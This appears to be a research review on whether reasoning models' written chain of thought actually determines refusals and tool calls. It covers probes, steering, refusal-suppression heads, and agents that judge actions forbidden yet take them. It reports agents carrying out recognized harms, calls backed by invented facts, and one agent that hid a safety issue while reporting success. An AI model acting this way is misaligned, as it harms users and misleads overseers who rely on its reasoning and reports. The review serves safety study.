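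The behavioral benefits varied by test and model. Compared with plain fine-tuning, adding reasoning to Gemma-2-9B's training reduced successful attacks on one test from 31% to 8% and refusals of harmless requests from 36% to 1%. Llama and Qwen also improved on both measures. But on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, Gemma's attack success rate fell only from 44% to 39%, Llama hardly improved, and Qwen did slightly worse.

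### Whether the text changes the answer

To test whether written reasoning affects refusal, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated five reasoning traces for each of about 2,400 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each trace. They scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance) and compared the variation in scores across all answers to a prompt with the variation among answers from the same trace.

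| Average standard deviation | All answers to a prompt | Answers from one trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Two of the four models are small ones that learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Holding the reasoning trace fixed made the answers more consistent in all four models, and in GPT-OSS-20B the trace nearly determined the answers.

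If the same prompt produces one reasoning trace that leads to refusal and another that leads to compliance, this is good evidence that the text affects the decision and isn't just a record of one made earlier. The network processes the prompt in the same way each time, and the traces differ only because the model picks some of its words at random, so the different outcomes must come from the different words.

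Written reasoning can affect whether a model refuses even when it contains no policy check. Yamaguchi and colleagues picked prompts for which the outcome depended strongly on the reasoning trace, cut the traces after each sentence, and let the model continue. In the Llama-based DeepSeek model, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For one prompt, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98, although neither mentioned a rule or judged the request. The openings had broadly similar effects in the Qwen-based model, which had learned from the same teacher model. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, also studied the Llama-based model and concluded that its internal activity and its written reasoning both help maintain refusal.

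In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually over the trace, as it would if the model were working through a check. OpenAI trained this model with deliberative alignment, and its traces cite policy. In one, the model names a policy on illicit behavior, writes that it disallows instructions for wrongdoing, and then refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitating a teacher's traces may give a model the form of deliberation without its full function. They also note that the models differ in size, so training may not fully explain the difference.

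GPT-OSS-20B's answers varied little even before the researchers held the reasoning trace fixed, because it refuses so many of these prompts every time. For those prompts, the test can't show whether the reasoning always leads to refusal or makes no difference.

### Intuition and reasoning in GPT-OSS-120B

A model could also assess harm before it starts to reason and then weigh that assessment against its reasoning. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) looked for this process in GPT-OSS-120B, the larger counterpart of GPT-OSS-20B. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both models provide their full chain of thought, so researchers can compare the text with the models' internal activity.

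The study found three separable directions in the residual stream, which it calls vectors:

| Vector | What it tracks | What steering along it does |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How harmful the request is, before any reasoning | Shifts behavior smoothly, but damages the model's abilities at high strength |
| Refusal | Refusal, which it separates from compliance better than the other two vectors do | Works unreliably and sends the model into endless deliberation |
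| Mismatch | Whether the reasoning fits the prompt | Subtracting it makes the model comply abruptly, and adding it makes the model doubt its reasoning and go in circles |

The refusal vector is easy to read but hard to use as a control, unlike the direction that COAI Research steered in GPT-OSS-20B.

According to the study, refusal in this model is an interaction of three things: an intuitive sense of harm, explicit reasoning, and a mechanism that determines whether the reasoning overrides the intuition. The mismatch vector carries out this last role. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why it would matter. Let $H$ be the harm signal before reasoning, $C$ the harm that the written reasoning finds, and $g$ the weight on the reasoning, from 0 to 1. The pressure to refuse is then

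$$R = (1-g)\,H + g\,C,$$

and the model declines when $R$ is above 5.

| Request | $H$ | $C$ | $R$ when $g = 0.2$ | $R$ when $g = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a frozen computer process | 7 | 1 | 5.8: declines | 2.2: answers |
| Email the customer records to a supplier | 2 | 9 | 3.4: sends | 7.6: declines |

The first request sounds alarming but is harmless, and the second sounds routine but breaks a rule. When the weight on reasoning is low, the model gets both wrong, even though its written policy check is correct each time. The check determines the answer only if that weight is high enough.

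The actual steering results don't fit this picture exactly. If subtracting the mismatch vector only made the model rely more on its reasoning, the model should refuse whenever that reasoning concluded that a request was forbidden. Abrupt compliance suggests that the steering also cuts the reasoning short or pushes the model directly toward an answer. The loops are easier to explain, since a model that keeps detecting a mismatch between its reasoning and the prompt might keep starting over. The three-part account is therefore plausible, but the experiments allow other explanations.

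### The refusal cliff

Reasoning can also end with the model apparently set to refuse, and the model then complies. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found this pattern in several reasoning models that are easy to attack. They trained a probe on 256 examples, using the last-layer vector at the final token. The refusals came from a set of harmful prompts and the normal answers from an ordinary chat dataset. For a vector $h_j$ at token $j$, the probe gives a refusal score between 0 and 1:

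$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(w \cdot h_j + b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the probe's learned weights and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into that range. The probe was right more than 95% of the time on held-out examples.

Yin and colleagues then scored every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In the poorly protected models, the score rose gradually to about the same level as in related models that refuse reliably. It stayed there until the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning, and then fell sharply. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Models that did well on safety tests, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, had little or no cliff, and in some the score rose at the end.

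The plateau may reflect detection of harm rather than an intention to refuse. The probe's training data paired refusals with harmful prompts and normal answers with harmless ones, so the probe could have learned to detect harm. It might then respond to the dangerous topic during the reasoning and to the coming reply at the closing tokens. Zhao and colleagues found much the same change in chat models between the end of the instruction and the end of the prompt. On this reading, the model detected harm throughout and decided whether to refuse only at the end, rather than deciding to refuse earlier and then reversing that decision.

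To explain the fall, Yin and colleagues measured how much each attention head raised or lowered the refusal score at the closing tokens. Most heads had little effect, but a few in the deeper layers, which the team named refusal suppression heads, lowered the score strongly. When they switched off the 3% of heads that suppressed refusal most, the share of harmful answers fell below 10%.

The drop in harmful answers is more informative than the rise in the refusal score. The researchers chose these heads because the heads lowered the refusal score, so removing them was almost bound to raise it, but could have left the answers unchanged. The result shows that the model can still either refuse or comply after it has finished reasoning. The ablation may also make the model refuse harmless prompts, which a test on harmful prompts can't show.

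They also used the cliff to choose training examples. If $I$ is the score on the plateau and $I'$ the score at the end, the size of the cliff is

$$M = I - I'.$$

An example with a plateau of 0.9 and a final score of 0.2 has a cliff of 0.7. The researchers selected the 700 examples with the largest cliffs from a safety dataset of about 40,000 and fine-tuned the two small DeepSeek models on them. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with the Llama-based model first and the Qwen-based model second.

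| Safety training | Examples | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0 and 31.2 | 19.0 and 38.0 |
| Full dataset | About 40,000 | 2.5 and 1.0 | 2.0 and 1.0 |
| Selected by a guard model | 5,616 | 4.0 and 1.5 | 6.5 and 1.8 |
| Largest cliffs | 700 | 5.0 and 3.0 | 6.0 and 6.0 |

Training on the small set gives most of the benefit of the full dataset and lowers the models' scores on a general knowledge test by at most 1 percentage point, compared with at least 2 for the full one. One would expect this if the models already recognized harm and only had to connect it to refusal. However, the comparison doesn't include a random set of 700 examples, which might have worked nearly as well.

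The reasoning itself contributes to the cliff. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the models answer, the cliff shrank and refusals increased. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in four Qwen3 models, which let users turn reasoning off. All four gave harmful answers more often with reasoning on. The rate rose from 10% to 16% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 8% to 23% in the 32-billion-parameter model. The longer traces were often about how to do the task well, such as by producing a detailed tutorial, and less about whether it was allowed.

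Inside Qwen3-4B, harmful and harmless prompts remained easy to tell apart with reasoning on or off. The signals for refusing and complying separated clearly only with reasoning off, and they overlapped within the reasoning text. Reasoning therefore weakened the link between detecting harm and refusing. Yan and colleagues also found attention heads that support refusal and focus on the empty space where the reasoning would have been. In this model, part of the refusal mechanism seems to depend on the model not having reasoned first.

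### When the written check decides

If the outcome is already settled when the reasoning begins, the written check can have little effect on it. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Using the model's activity at the first reasoning token, a probe ranked prompts the model would refuse above those it would answer 84% to 95% of the time. The first word alone predicted refusal much less well, so the probe wasn't relying on how the trace opened. Researchers can also sometimes predict, before an agent reasons, which tool it will choose.

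Being able to predict a refusal early doesn't prove that the model decided early. A model that always reasons carefully about requests for weapons, and always concludes that it should refuse, is just as predictable as one that ignores its reasoning. The probe also compares different prompts, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues compared different traces for the same prompt. Both results can be true if the prompt determines the decision in most cases and the written reasoning does so only in borderline ones.

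Ri and colleagues also cut traces short and sampled eight answers from each. They measured disagreement as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of answers that were refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers match. After only 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 in every model, which is roughly the value when one answer in twenty differs from the rest. So if a check determines whether the model refuses, it usually does so near the start of the trace.

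More direct evidence comes from places where the stance in the written reasoning changes, for instance from "the user may be a researcher" to "this is still disallowed". Ri and colleagues generated 100 answers from the trace up to each change and 100 from the trace including it. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a change of stance, and 71% to 92% of the changes had no significant effect on the answers. Most came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. The changes that had an effect nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text implied.

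From the study's averages, about 8% of changes of stance mattered in Qwen3-8B and 28% in GPT-OSS-20B, although GPT-OSS-20B changed its stance far less often. This fits the finding that GPT-OSS-20B's decisions form gradually over the trace. Turning reasoning on mainly led GPT-OSS-20B to refuse more requests, both harmless and harmful, while the other three models complied more with both. Reasoning therefore affected some decisions in every model, but it didn't consistently help any of them distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

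A written check is most likely to determine the answer when the request is borderline, the model was trained to reason about a policy, and its refusal signal doesn't collapse at the end of its reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B meets these conditions best, since fixing its reasoning trace almost completely determines its answer. In the small DeepSeek models, the opening words can determine the answer before any check, and attention heads at the closing tokens can still make the model comply with a request it has recognized as harmful. For an obvious request, the outcome is often predictable from the start, and whether the check contributes can't be determined from these experiments.

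Training a model to write a safety check doesn't ensure that the check works. Ri and colleagues evaluated R1-ACT, a method that fine-tunes models on traces with an explicit step for assessing harm. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered compliance with harmful requests from 87% to 57% but raised refusals of harmless ones from 6% to 38%. In the other three models, it increased both kinds of error. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, went from complying with 27% of harmful requests to 55%, so fine-tuning on checks it didn't write may have disrupted the ones it already had.

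These studies also don't settle the rule test, because they vary the request or the reasoning but never the policy. In the invented trace, a researcher could change "the policy has no exception for urgency" to "the policy exempts urgent requests" and let the model continue. If the model then sent the customer records, its decision would depend on the rule it had written down, not only on the presence of customer data.

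## Whether a tool call is chosen before the reasoning is written

A written assessment can't cause a choice the model has already made. Suppose the assistant with the customer records has chosen to send the email before it writes any reasoning. It may then write that the supplier is outside the company, or that urgent requests are fine, but it sends the email either way.

Agents act through tool calls. To send an email, for example, the model writes structured text that names a tool and its inputs, and other software carries out the call. At each step, the model can instead reply in ordinary words. Researchers can easily score whether the model calls a tool, and they can look for that choice in the network at any point before the call.

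### Reading the choice at the end of the prompt

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for the tool-call choice in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two sets of requests. In the first, When2Call, each request comes with a list of tools, and the right response may be to call one, answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that the tools can't help. The second, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that none of the listed tools fits.

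The researchers let each model reason and act, and recorded whether it called a tool. They then trained a separate probe at each of nine token positions, from the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, to the first token after the reasoning.

They report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5. If a probe scores three calls at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two non-calls at 0.5 and 0.2, the call has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A probe that always predicts the more common outcome can have high accuracy, but its AUROC is 0.5.

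Before the first reasoning token, the probes' AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.9 in the fourth. It dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and rose to nearly 1 by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at the end more than 80% of the time. When they differed, either the model changed its choice while reasoning or one of the probes was wrong. Early and final predictions matched less often in GPT-OSS-20B, which fits the earlier evidence that this model's refusals depend on its reasoning.

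However, the study reports no text-only baseline, a classifier given the words of the prompt but not the model's activity. Some When2Call requests come with an empty tool list, so no call would make sense. The BFCL set takes the cases that need a call from different collections than the cases that don't. A probe that detected only whether a listed tool fits the request would probably do well on both sets. The model could have that information at the end of the prompt and still make its choice later.

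A model may choose a tool before it writes its reasoning. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted which tool a request needed from a model's activity at the last prompt token, but a separate text encoder that saw only the request did about as well. To test whether the activity reflected the model's own choice, they shuffled the tool list, which sometimes made a model pick a different tool for the same request. If it did, the activity should match the tool picked under the same ordering more often than the tool picked under the other one. In Gemma 3 4B it did, by 172 cases to 75. The count was 76 to 76 in Qwen3-4B and 92 to 80 in Llama-3.1-8B, too close to pass the test they had set in advance.

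### Steering the choice

To test whether the early signal affects the action, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the average difference in the model's activations, at the last prompt token, between requests that led to a call and requests that didn't. They added this difference to the activations to induce calls and subtracted it to suppress them, each time on 100 requests not used in training. The table gives the percentage of choices that flipped at the strongest setting.

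| | When2Call: suppress | When2Call: induce | BFCL: suppress | BFCL: induce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 49 | 62 | 26 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 18 | 29 | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, reasoning on | 11 | 21 | 58 | 79 |

With reasoning on, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of choices, though the paper's abstract gives the lower end as 7%. Steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

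When steering changed whether the model called a tool, its reasoning usually supported the new choice. Asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it had no way to play music. When steered toward a call, it reasoned that the user must have meant the volume control and set the volume to 100. Asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, it normally called the search tool at once. When calls were suppressed, it wrote nearly three times as much, including doubts about whether the tool also needed a state, and ended by asking the user for more details.

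Two other language models compared the steered responses with the originals. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the 62 calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the reasoning contained invented facts, default values or user intentions that supported the call. In the other five, the reasoning mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. When steering suppressed a call, the reasoning was more often long and hesitant.

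There is good evidence that a reader of these traces would see what looks like a check and be wrong about why the model acted. It is less clear that the model chose the call before writing its reasoning, because the researchers steered it while it processed the prompt, wrote its reasoning and made the call. The steering direction could have changed the reasoning sentence by sentence, and the changed reasoning could then have caused the call. The direction could also have acted directly on the token that opens the call.

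The results for Qwen3-4B suggest that the reasoning helps determine whether the model calls a tool. On When2Call, steering suppressed 49% of calls with reasoning on but only 18% with it off. If the choice were already made before the reasoning began, and the reasoning didn't affect it, turning the reasoning off shouldn't weaken steering so much. A cleaner experiment would steer only while the model reads the prompt, then let it reason without steering.

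### A choice that appears only at the end

Mendi and Bent (2026) found nearly the opposite timing in *Why2Speak*. In their task, Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Each synthetic conversation contains a gap that an assistant might fill, such as a factual error or an undefined term. As with a tool call, the model chooses between acting and abstaining.

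A classifier given only the text predicted the model's decision with an AUROC of 0.631. A probe on the model's activity before the reasoning did hardly better, at 0.664. Probes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning scored between 0.64 and 0.68. AUROC jumped to 0.976 at the end of the reasoning, where the refusal cliff also occurs.

The jump alone proves little, since the model may have already written its conclusion by then and the probe could simply be detecting that text. The long flat stretch before the jump is more informative, because the probes found almost no signal there beyond what the text already revealed. That result comes from 196 short extracts. On full conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal beyond the text baseline, so the choice may sometimes begin to form sooner.

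Another set of probes classified which of five kinds of gap the conversation contained. Their balanced accuracy, which weights each kind equally, was 0.51 before the reasoning and 0.34 at the end, compared with 0.20 for chance. So the model represents the kind of gap early and the decision late, as one would expect if it assessed the situation and then chose. But the kind of gap is a property of the conversation, so representing it may only mean that the model has understood what it read.

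They also tested whether the reasoning affects the decision. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 28% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40%, so much of the effect comes from disturbing the usual format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved about 13 percentage points more of the original decisions than the filler did, so the content of the reasoning has a modest effect.

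### What could explain the disagreement

The tasks differ in how much working out they need. A network can probably determine in a single pass that a volume control doesn't play songs. Judging whether a group of people would benefit from an interruption is harder, and Qwen3-8B does it poorly even with reasoning.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) provides the best evidence for this explanation, because it compares different tasks using the same models and method. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso gave five chat models four kinds of yes-or-no question and trained probes on the models' activity just before the reasoning. The probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC between 0.81 and 1.00 on questions about anachronisms, social norms and sports, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning also helped most overall on deduction, where it raised the accuracy of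 Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%.

On this account, both timing results can be right, because the choice is often present before the reasoning when the network can make it in one pass, and otherwise forms as the model writes. Refusals followed a similar pattern, with the prompt determining most of them and the reasoning affecting the borderline ones. But Cox and colleagues had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried, so results from ordinary chat models may not fully apply to reasoning models.

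Differences in method probably contribute too. Mendi and Bent compared cases within the same kind of gap, because mixing cases from different sources had made the early signal look stronger than it was. Esakkiraja and colleagues used such a mixture for their BFCL set. Their early scores might fall if they controlled for this in the same way, though nobody has measured by how much.

How researchers train and run a model seems to matter more than which model they choose, since both studies include a Qwen3 model. When Mendi and Bent fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to decide without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 using the text alone. So their method can detect an early choice when there is one.

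### Needing a tool and calling it

Probes applied before a call may partly detect the model's assessment of whether it needs a tool, which the model then ignores. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, labeled a task as needing a tool if the model failed at it without one. In six models, probes predicted this label before the reply with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. But the models called tools far more often than necessary. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 tasks that most models can do unaided.

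Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, found the reverse error in GPT-OSS-20B, which skipped the tool call on 34% of the steps that required one. Their probe for tool need flagged about 75% of these missed steps. It also flagged 74% of all tool-requiring steps in their test data, so it seems to fire about equally often whether or not the model goes on to call the tool. A signal like that reflects whether the task needs a tool, but is little help in predicting whether the model will call one.

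An assessment written at the start of a reply can still change whether the model calls a tool. Sun and colleagues used their probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". When the model continued from that sentence, tool calls fell by 38%, with an accuracy loss of 1.7%. The sentence came from the researchers, though, not from the model's own reasoning.

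### A default toward calling, with a veto

One explanation for the unnecessary calls is that an agent's setup already pushes it toward calling. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off, so that the first token of the reply shows whether it calls a tool. They built pairs of coding prompts that differ in one verb. For example, "Save the function body in solve.py" leads to a call, but replacing "Save" with "Explore" leads to a written answer. They kept only the pairs that showed this contrast.

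The tool-call vector is the average difference in activations between the execution prompts ("Save") and the analysis prompts ("Explore"), taken over 300 pairs at the last prompt token in layer 24. Adding it to new analysis prompts produced a call every time, and subtracting it from new execution prompts prevented every call. With its length adjusted, the vector did the same for prompts about sending email. In long customer-service sessions with many tools, adding it turned 70% of text replies into calls, and subtracting it stopped 37% of calls. Random vectors of the same length changed at most 1.5% of these choices.

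To test whether a word like "save" pushes the model toward calling the tool, Gong and colleagues tried neutral verbs, such as "handle". They also removed parts of the setup, the fixed text that gives the model its role, describes the tool and shows the format of a call. The table gives the average probability that the reply opens with a call.

| Setup | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
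| Complete | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| No tool description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| No format template | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The format template makes calling a tool the default, and the tool description makes it easier for the request to suppress that default. Greetings and empty messages produced no calls, so the default also requires a task.

The suppression comes largely from features in layers 21 to 23 that are more active on analysis requests and push against the tool-call vector. Removing five of these features, out of about 655,000 in the layers examined, raised the call rate on analysis requests from 3% to 25.5%. Removing random suppressing features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. Most of the suppression remained after the five were removed, so many other features must contribute. In all seven models tested, from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite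 families, suppression on analysis requests contributed more to the contrast between the two request types than anything specific to execution requests.

This looks more like a default with a veto than an assessment followed by a choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the setup contributes 8 points toward calling a tool, the request subtracts a veto $V$, and the model makes the call when $8 - V$ is above 5. "Save" might give a veto of 1 and "Explore" a veto of 7, so only the first leads to a call. If the network doesn't detect a reason to hold back, $V$ is 0 and the call goes ahead even though nothing has approved it. An assistant wired this way would email the customer records unless the company's rule raised the veto enough to block the call.

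The veto does involve some assessment. The verb "review" led to a call only 4% of the time when the available tool wrote files, but every time when the tool submitted reviews. So the veto depends on whether the tool suits the request, not just on the verb. But the vetoed calls in these experiments were all unnecessary rather than forbidden, and it is still unknown whether a company's rule can trigger the same veto.

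Because reasoning was off, the study also can't show what written reasoning would add. *Why2Speak* provides a hint, since it tested the same model, Qwen3-8B. Without reasoning, the model spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and with reasoning it spoke at 23%. Much of its restraint in that task seems to depend on reasoning first.

### Risk, or only which tool comes next

An agent that checks itself would need to assess a call's danger as well as its usefulness. Tatsat and Shater trained a second probe to predict the risk of the next call from features active just before it. Low-risk calls only look things up, medium-risk calls create or change something within limits, and high-risk calls include logins, outgoing messages and running commands.

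| | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy of always answering "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| Medium-risk calls identified | 24 of 42 | 21 of 45 |
| High-risk calls identified | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |

The accuracy figures are high mainly because nearly nine in ten calls are low-risk. The probe is only slightly more accurate than always guessing "low-risk", but it is still useful because it catches about 70% of high-risk calls, though only about half of medium-risk ones. Probes trained on the model's full activity, rather than on features extracted from it, were more accurate, at 94.0% and 96.3%.

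Probably none of these probes detects risk. The risk tiers come from keywords in the tools' names, so calls to the same tool generally get the same label. For example, emailing a public price list gets the same label as emailing customer records. A probe could get a perfect score by detecting only which tool the model is about to call.

Tatsat and Shater report that the probe's strongest features concern passwords, accounts and logins, and suggest that the probe picks up the likely consequences from the context. But the high-risk tier includes tools for registering users and changing passwords, so these words would appear around those tools anyway.

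The probe also did poorly on BFCL, where it had no further training. It matched the risk labels only 47% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 44% for Gemma. Some of the mismatch may come from the labels, because the researchers had to fit unfamiliar tools into their three tiers. But in one stock-trading session the probe rated all five steps high-risk, including two that only looked up order details and account information, so it may have been responding to the subject of trading.

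A better test would keep the tool the same and change the consequences, for example by sending the same spreadsheet to a colleague and then to an outside supplier. If the probe's score rose for the supplier, the probe would be detecting more than the tool's name. Researchers would then have to change that signal inside the model and see whether the call changes, since agents can label an action as one that should be blocked and still prefer it. Tatsat and Shater removed features only from the input to their tool-need probe, which shows what the probe relies on but not what the model relies on.

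## Agents that judge an action forbidden and still prefer it

A probe may detect only which tool an agent is about to call, but researchers can also ask the agent whether the call is allowed. They can then put the same agent in the same situation and see whether it makes the call. An agent that judges an action forbidden and still prefers or takes it has a judgment-action gap.

### From knowing a risk to avoiding it

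*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap with three tests built from the same 328 records of agents doing something risky. In the knowledge test, the model reads a general description of the situation, such as an agent deleting files to free disk space without checking whether they matter, and judges whether this is risky. In the identification test, it judges the full record. In the execution test, it receives the record up to the risky step and takes over as the agent.

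The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, passed the knowledge test more than 98% of the time. They passed the identification test 60% to 88% of the time and the execution test only 5% to 26% of the time. The drop from identification to execution was no smaller in more capable models.

These figures probably overstate the gap. Every record contains a risk, so a model that called everything risky would pass the first two tests every time. The records also come from runs in which agents had already acted riskily, and only the highest safety score counted as a pass on the third test. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised GPT-4o's execution score from 9% to 54%, so the models could use more of their knowledge when prompted. The team's main remedy was a separate verifier that critiques each proposed action.

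*SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer, and it avoids the first problem by pairing each harmful task with a similar harmless one. With written reasoning on, the agents answered "stop" on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the harmless ones, so they could tell the two apart. When they acted, they still carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful tasks, and they had answered "stop" on 81% to 89% of those.

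Recognizing a harm still seems to make agents less likely to carry it out. A hypothetical agent at the midpoint of each of these ranges would carry out about 31% of the harms it recognized and about 80% of those it missed.

An agent that can judge an action when asked may also never make that judgment while working. In 98.8% of harmful runs without written reasoning, the agent never mentioned the fact about a person that made the action harmful. With written reasoning, an agent could state the conflict and go ahead anyway. One agent noted a potential safety issue, confirmed the action, and reported success without telling the user about the issue.

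### Noticing a risk and assessing it

How much an agent writes about a risk is related to what it does next. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut off records of tool use at a critical decision and had 20 models write the next thought and action. This gave 1,249 test items. A panel of three language models graded each thought on four levels, illustrated here with invented thoughts about the customer records.

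| Level | What the thought contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sign of the risk | "I'll attach the spreadsheet and send it." |
| 1 | The risky fact, treated as routine | "The file has customers' phone numbers. Sending it now." |
| 2 | The fact as a reason for concern | "These are customer records, so I should check first." |
| 3 | A predicted consequence | "If I send this, customers' private data will leave the company." |

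The differences were clearest when there was no safe way to fulfill the request. At level 0, five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, acted unsafely 64% to 77% of the time. Merely noticing the risk barely helped, as 75% to 95% of actions at level 1 were unsafe. At level 2, the leading models' rate was 33 to 67 percentage points lower, and at level 3 it fell by another 8 to 26 points.

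This is a correlation, and obvious dangers may produce both fuller assessments and safer actions. The grades are also rough. In a validation sample, a panel of five language models agreed with people on only 68% of the thoughts. In a more direct test, Shang and colleagues removed the written thought from 150 items, and unsafe actions rose by 0.6 to 10.7 points in the four models. Writing a thought seems to help, but by much less than the differences between levels suggest.

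The study's rates also show how often models act unsafely after assessing a risk. The table covers scenarios with no safe way to fulfill the request. Its middle column is calculated from the published figures.

| | Thoughts at level 2 or 3 | Unsafe actions after these thoughts | Unsafe actions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 13% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 22% | 32% |
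| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 56% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35% | 14% | 58% |

GPT-OSS-20B rarely assessed the risk, but it usually acted safely when it did. That fits the earlier evidence that its written reasoning affects its refusals. Llama-3.3-70B assessed the risk more often, but acted unsafely in more than half of those cases. Better risk assessment would probably help GPT-OSS-20B more than Llama, which often already assesses the risk.

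In one scenario that closely resembles the customer-records example, a user asks an agent to check a file of customers' names, emails and phone numbers for sensitive data, then share it with an outside marketing agency. Eight of nine models held back. In a second version, the user approves sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and is unavailable for questions. All nine models sent the file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still raised concerns about privacy law before sending it, which is a judgment-action gap. The other seven that had held back now treated the contents as ordinary marketing data, so their assessment changed along with their action. However, sending the file is less clearly forbidden in the second version, because the user's approval arguably changes what is allowed.

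### Refusing in words and acting through tools

Models also treat a request differently when they can carry it out with a tool. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched requests with and without tools. They used fixed rules to identify forbidden calls, such as those made without a required approval. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to a forbidden call when tools were available. Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered the rate of forbidden calls from 37% to 11% in Llama-3.1-70B but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports 219 cases across six leading models in which the model refused in words but still attempted a forbidden call, despite similar reminders.

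A model can refuse a request in writing and still act on it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found in *Before Retrieval Begins* that seven open models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the tool calls they made for harmful requests. The tool only fetched a web page, so the calls did little damage, but the result shows that a written refusal doesn't mean the model took no action.

Tools could cause these differences by weakening the model's assessment of harm or by weakening the effect of that assessment on refusal. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found more support for the second explanation in eight open models. When tools were present, harm was still easy to read from the models' internal activity, but the models needed a stronger harm signal before they refused.

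Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of harmful requests in ordinary chat and about as many when a system prompt gave it the role of an agent. Refusals fell to 40% when the prompt also listed tools that could carry out the request, even though the instructions still asked for an answer in words. They fell to 10% when the instructions asked for a tool call. The harm signals in chat and tool use depend on partly different components, so equal readings in the two settings may not mean that the model judges the requests equally harmful.

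Gupta and colleagues also found that the refusal signal was weaker with tools present in four of their five models. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar gap outside safety. It examines cases where a model's tool calls don't match its need for a tool, and attributes most of them to the step between recognizing the need and acting on it.

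### The same scenario as a judgment and as a choice

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested whether models' judgments and actions follow a stated policy. Each scenario gives the model a user's task, some facts about a simulated workspace and a list of tools. The policies cover matters such as approval, consent and who may receive data. In one version of the scenario, the model must answer ALLOW or BLOCK for a proposed action, and in the other it must choose the next tool call.

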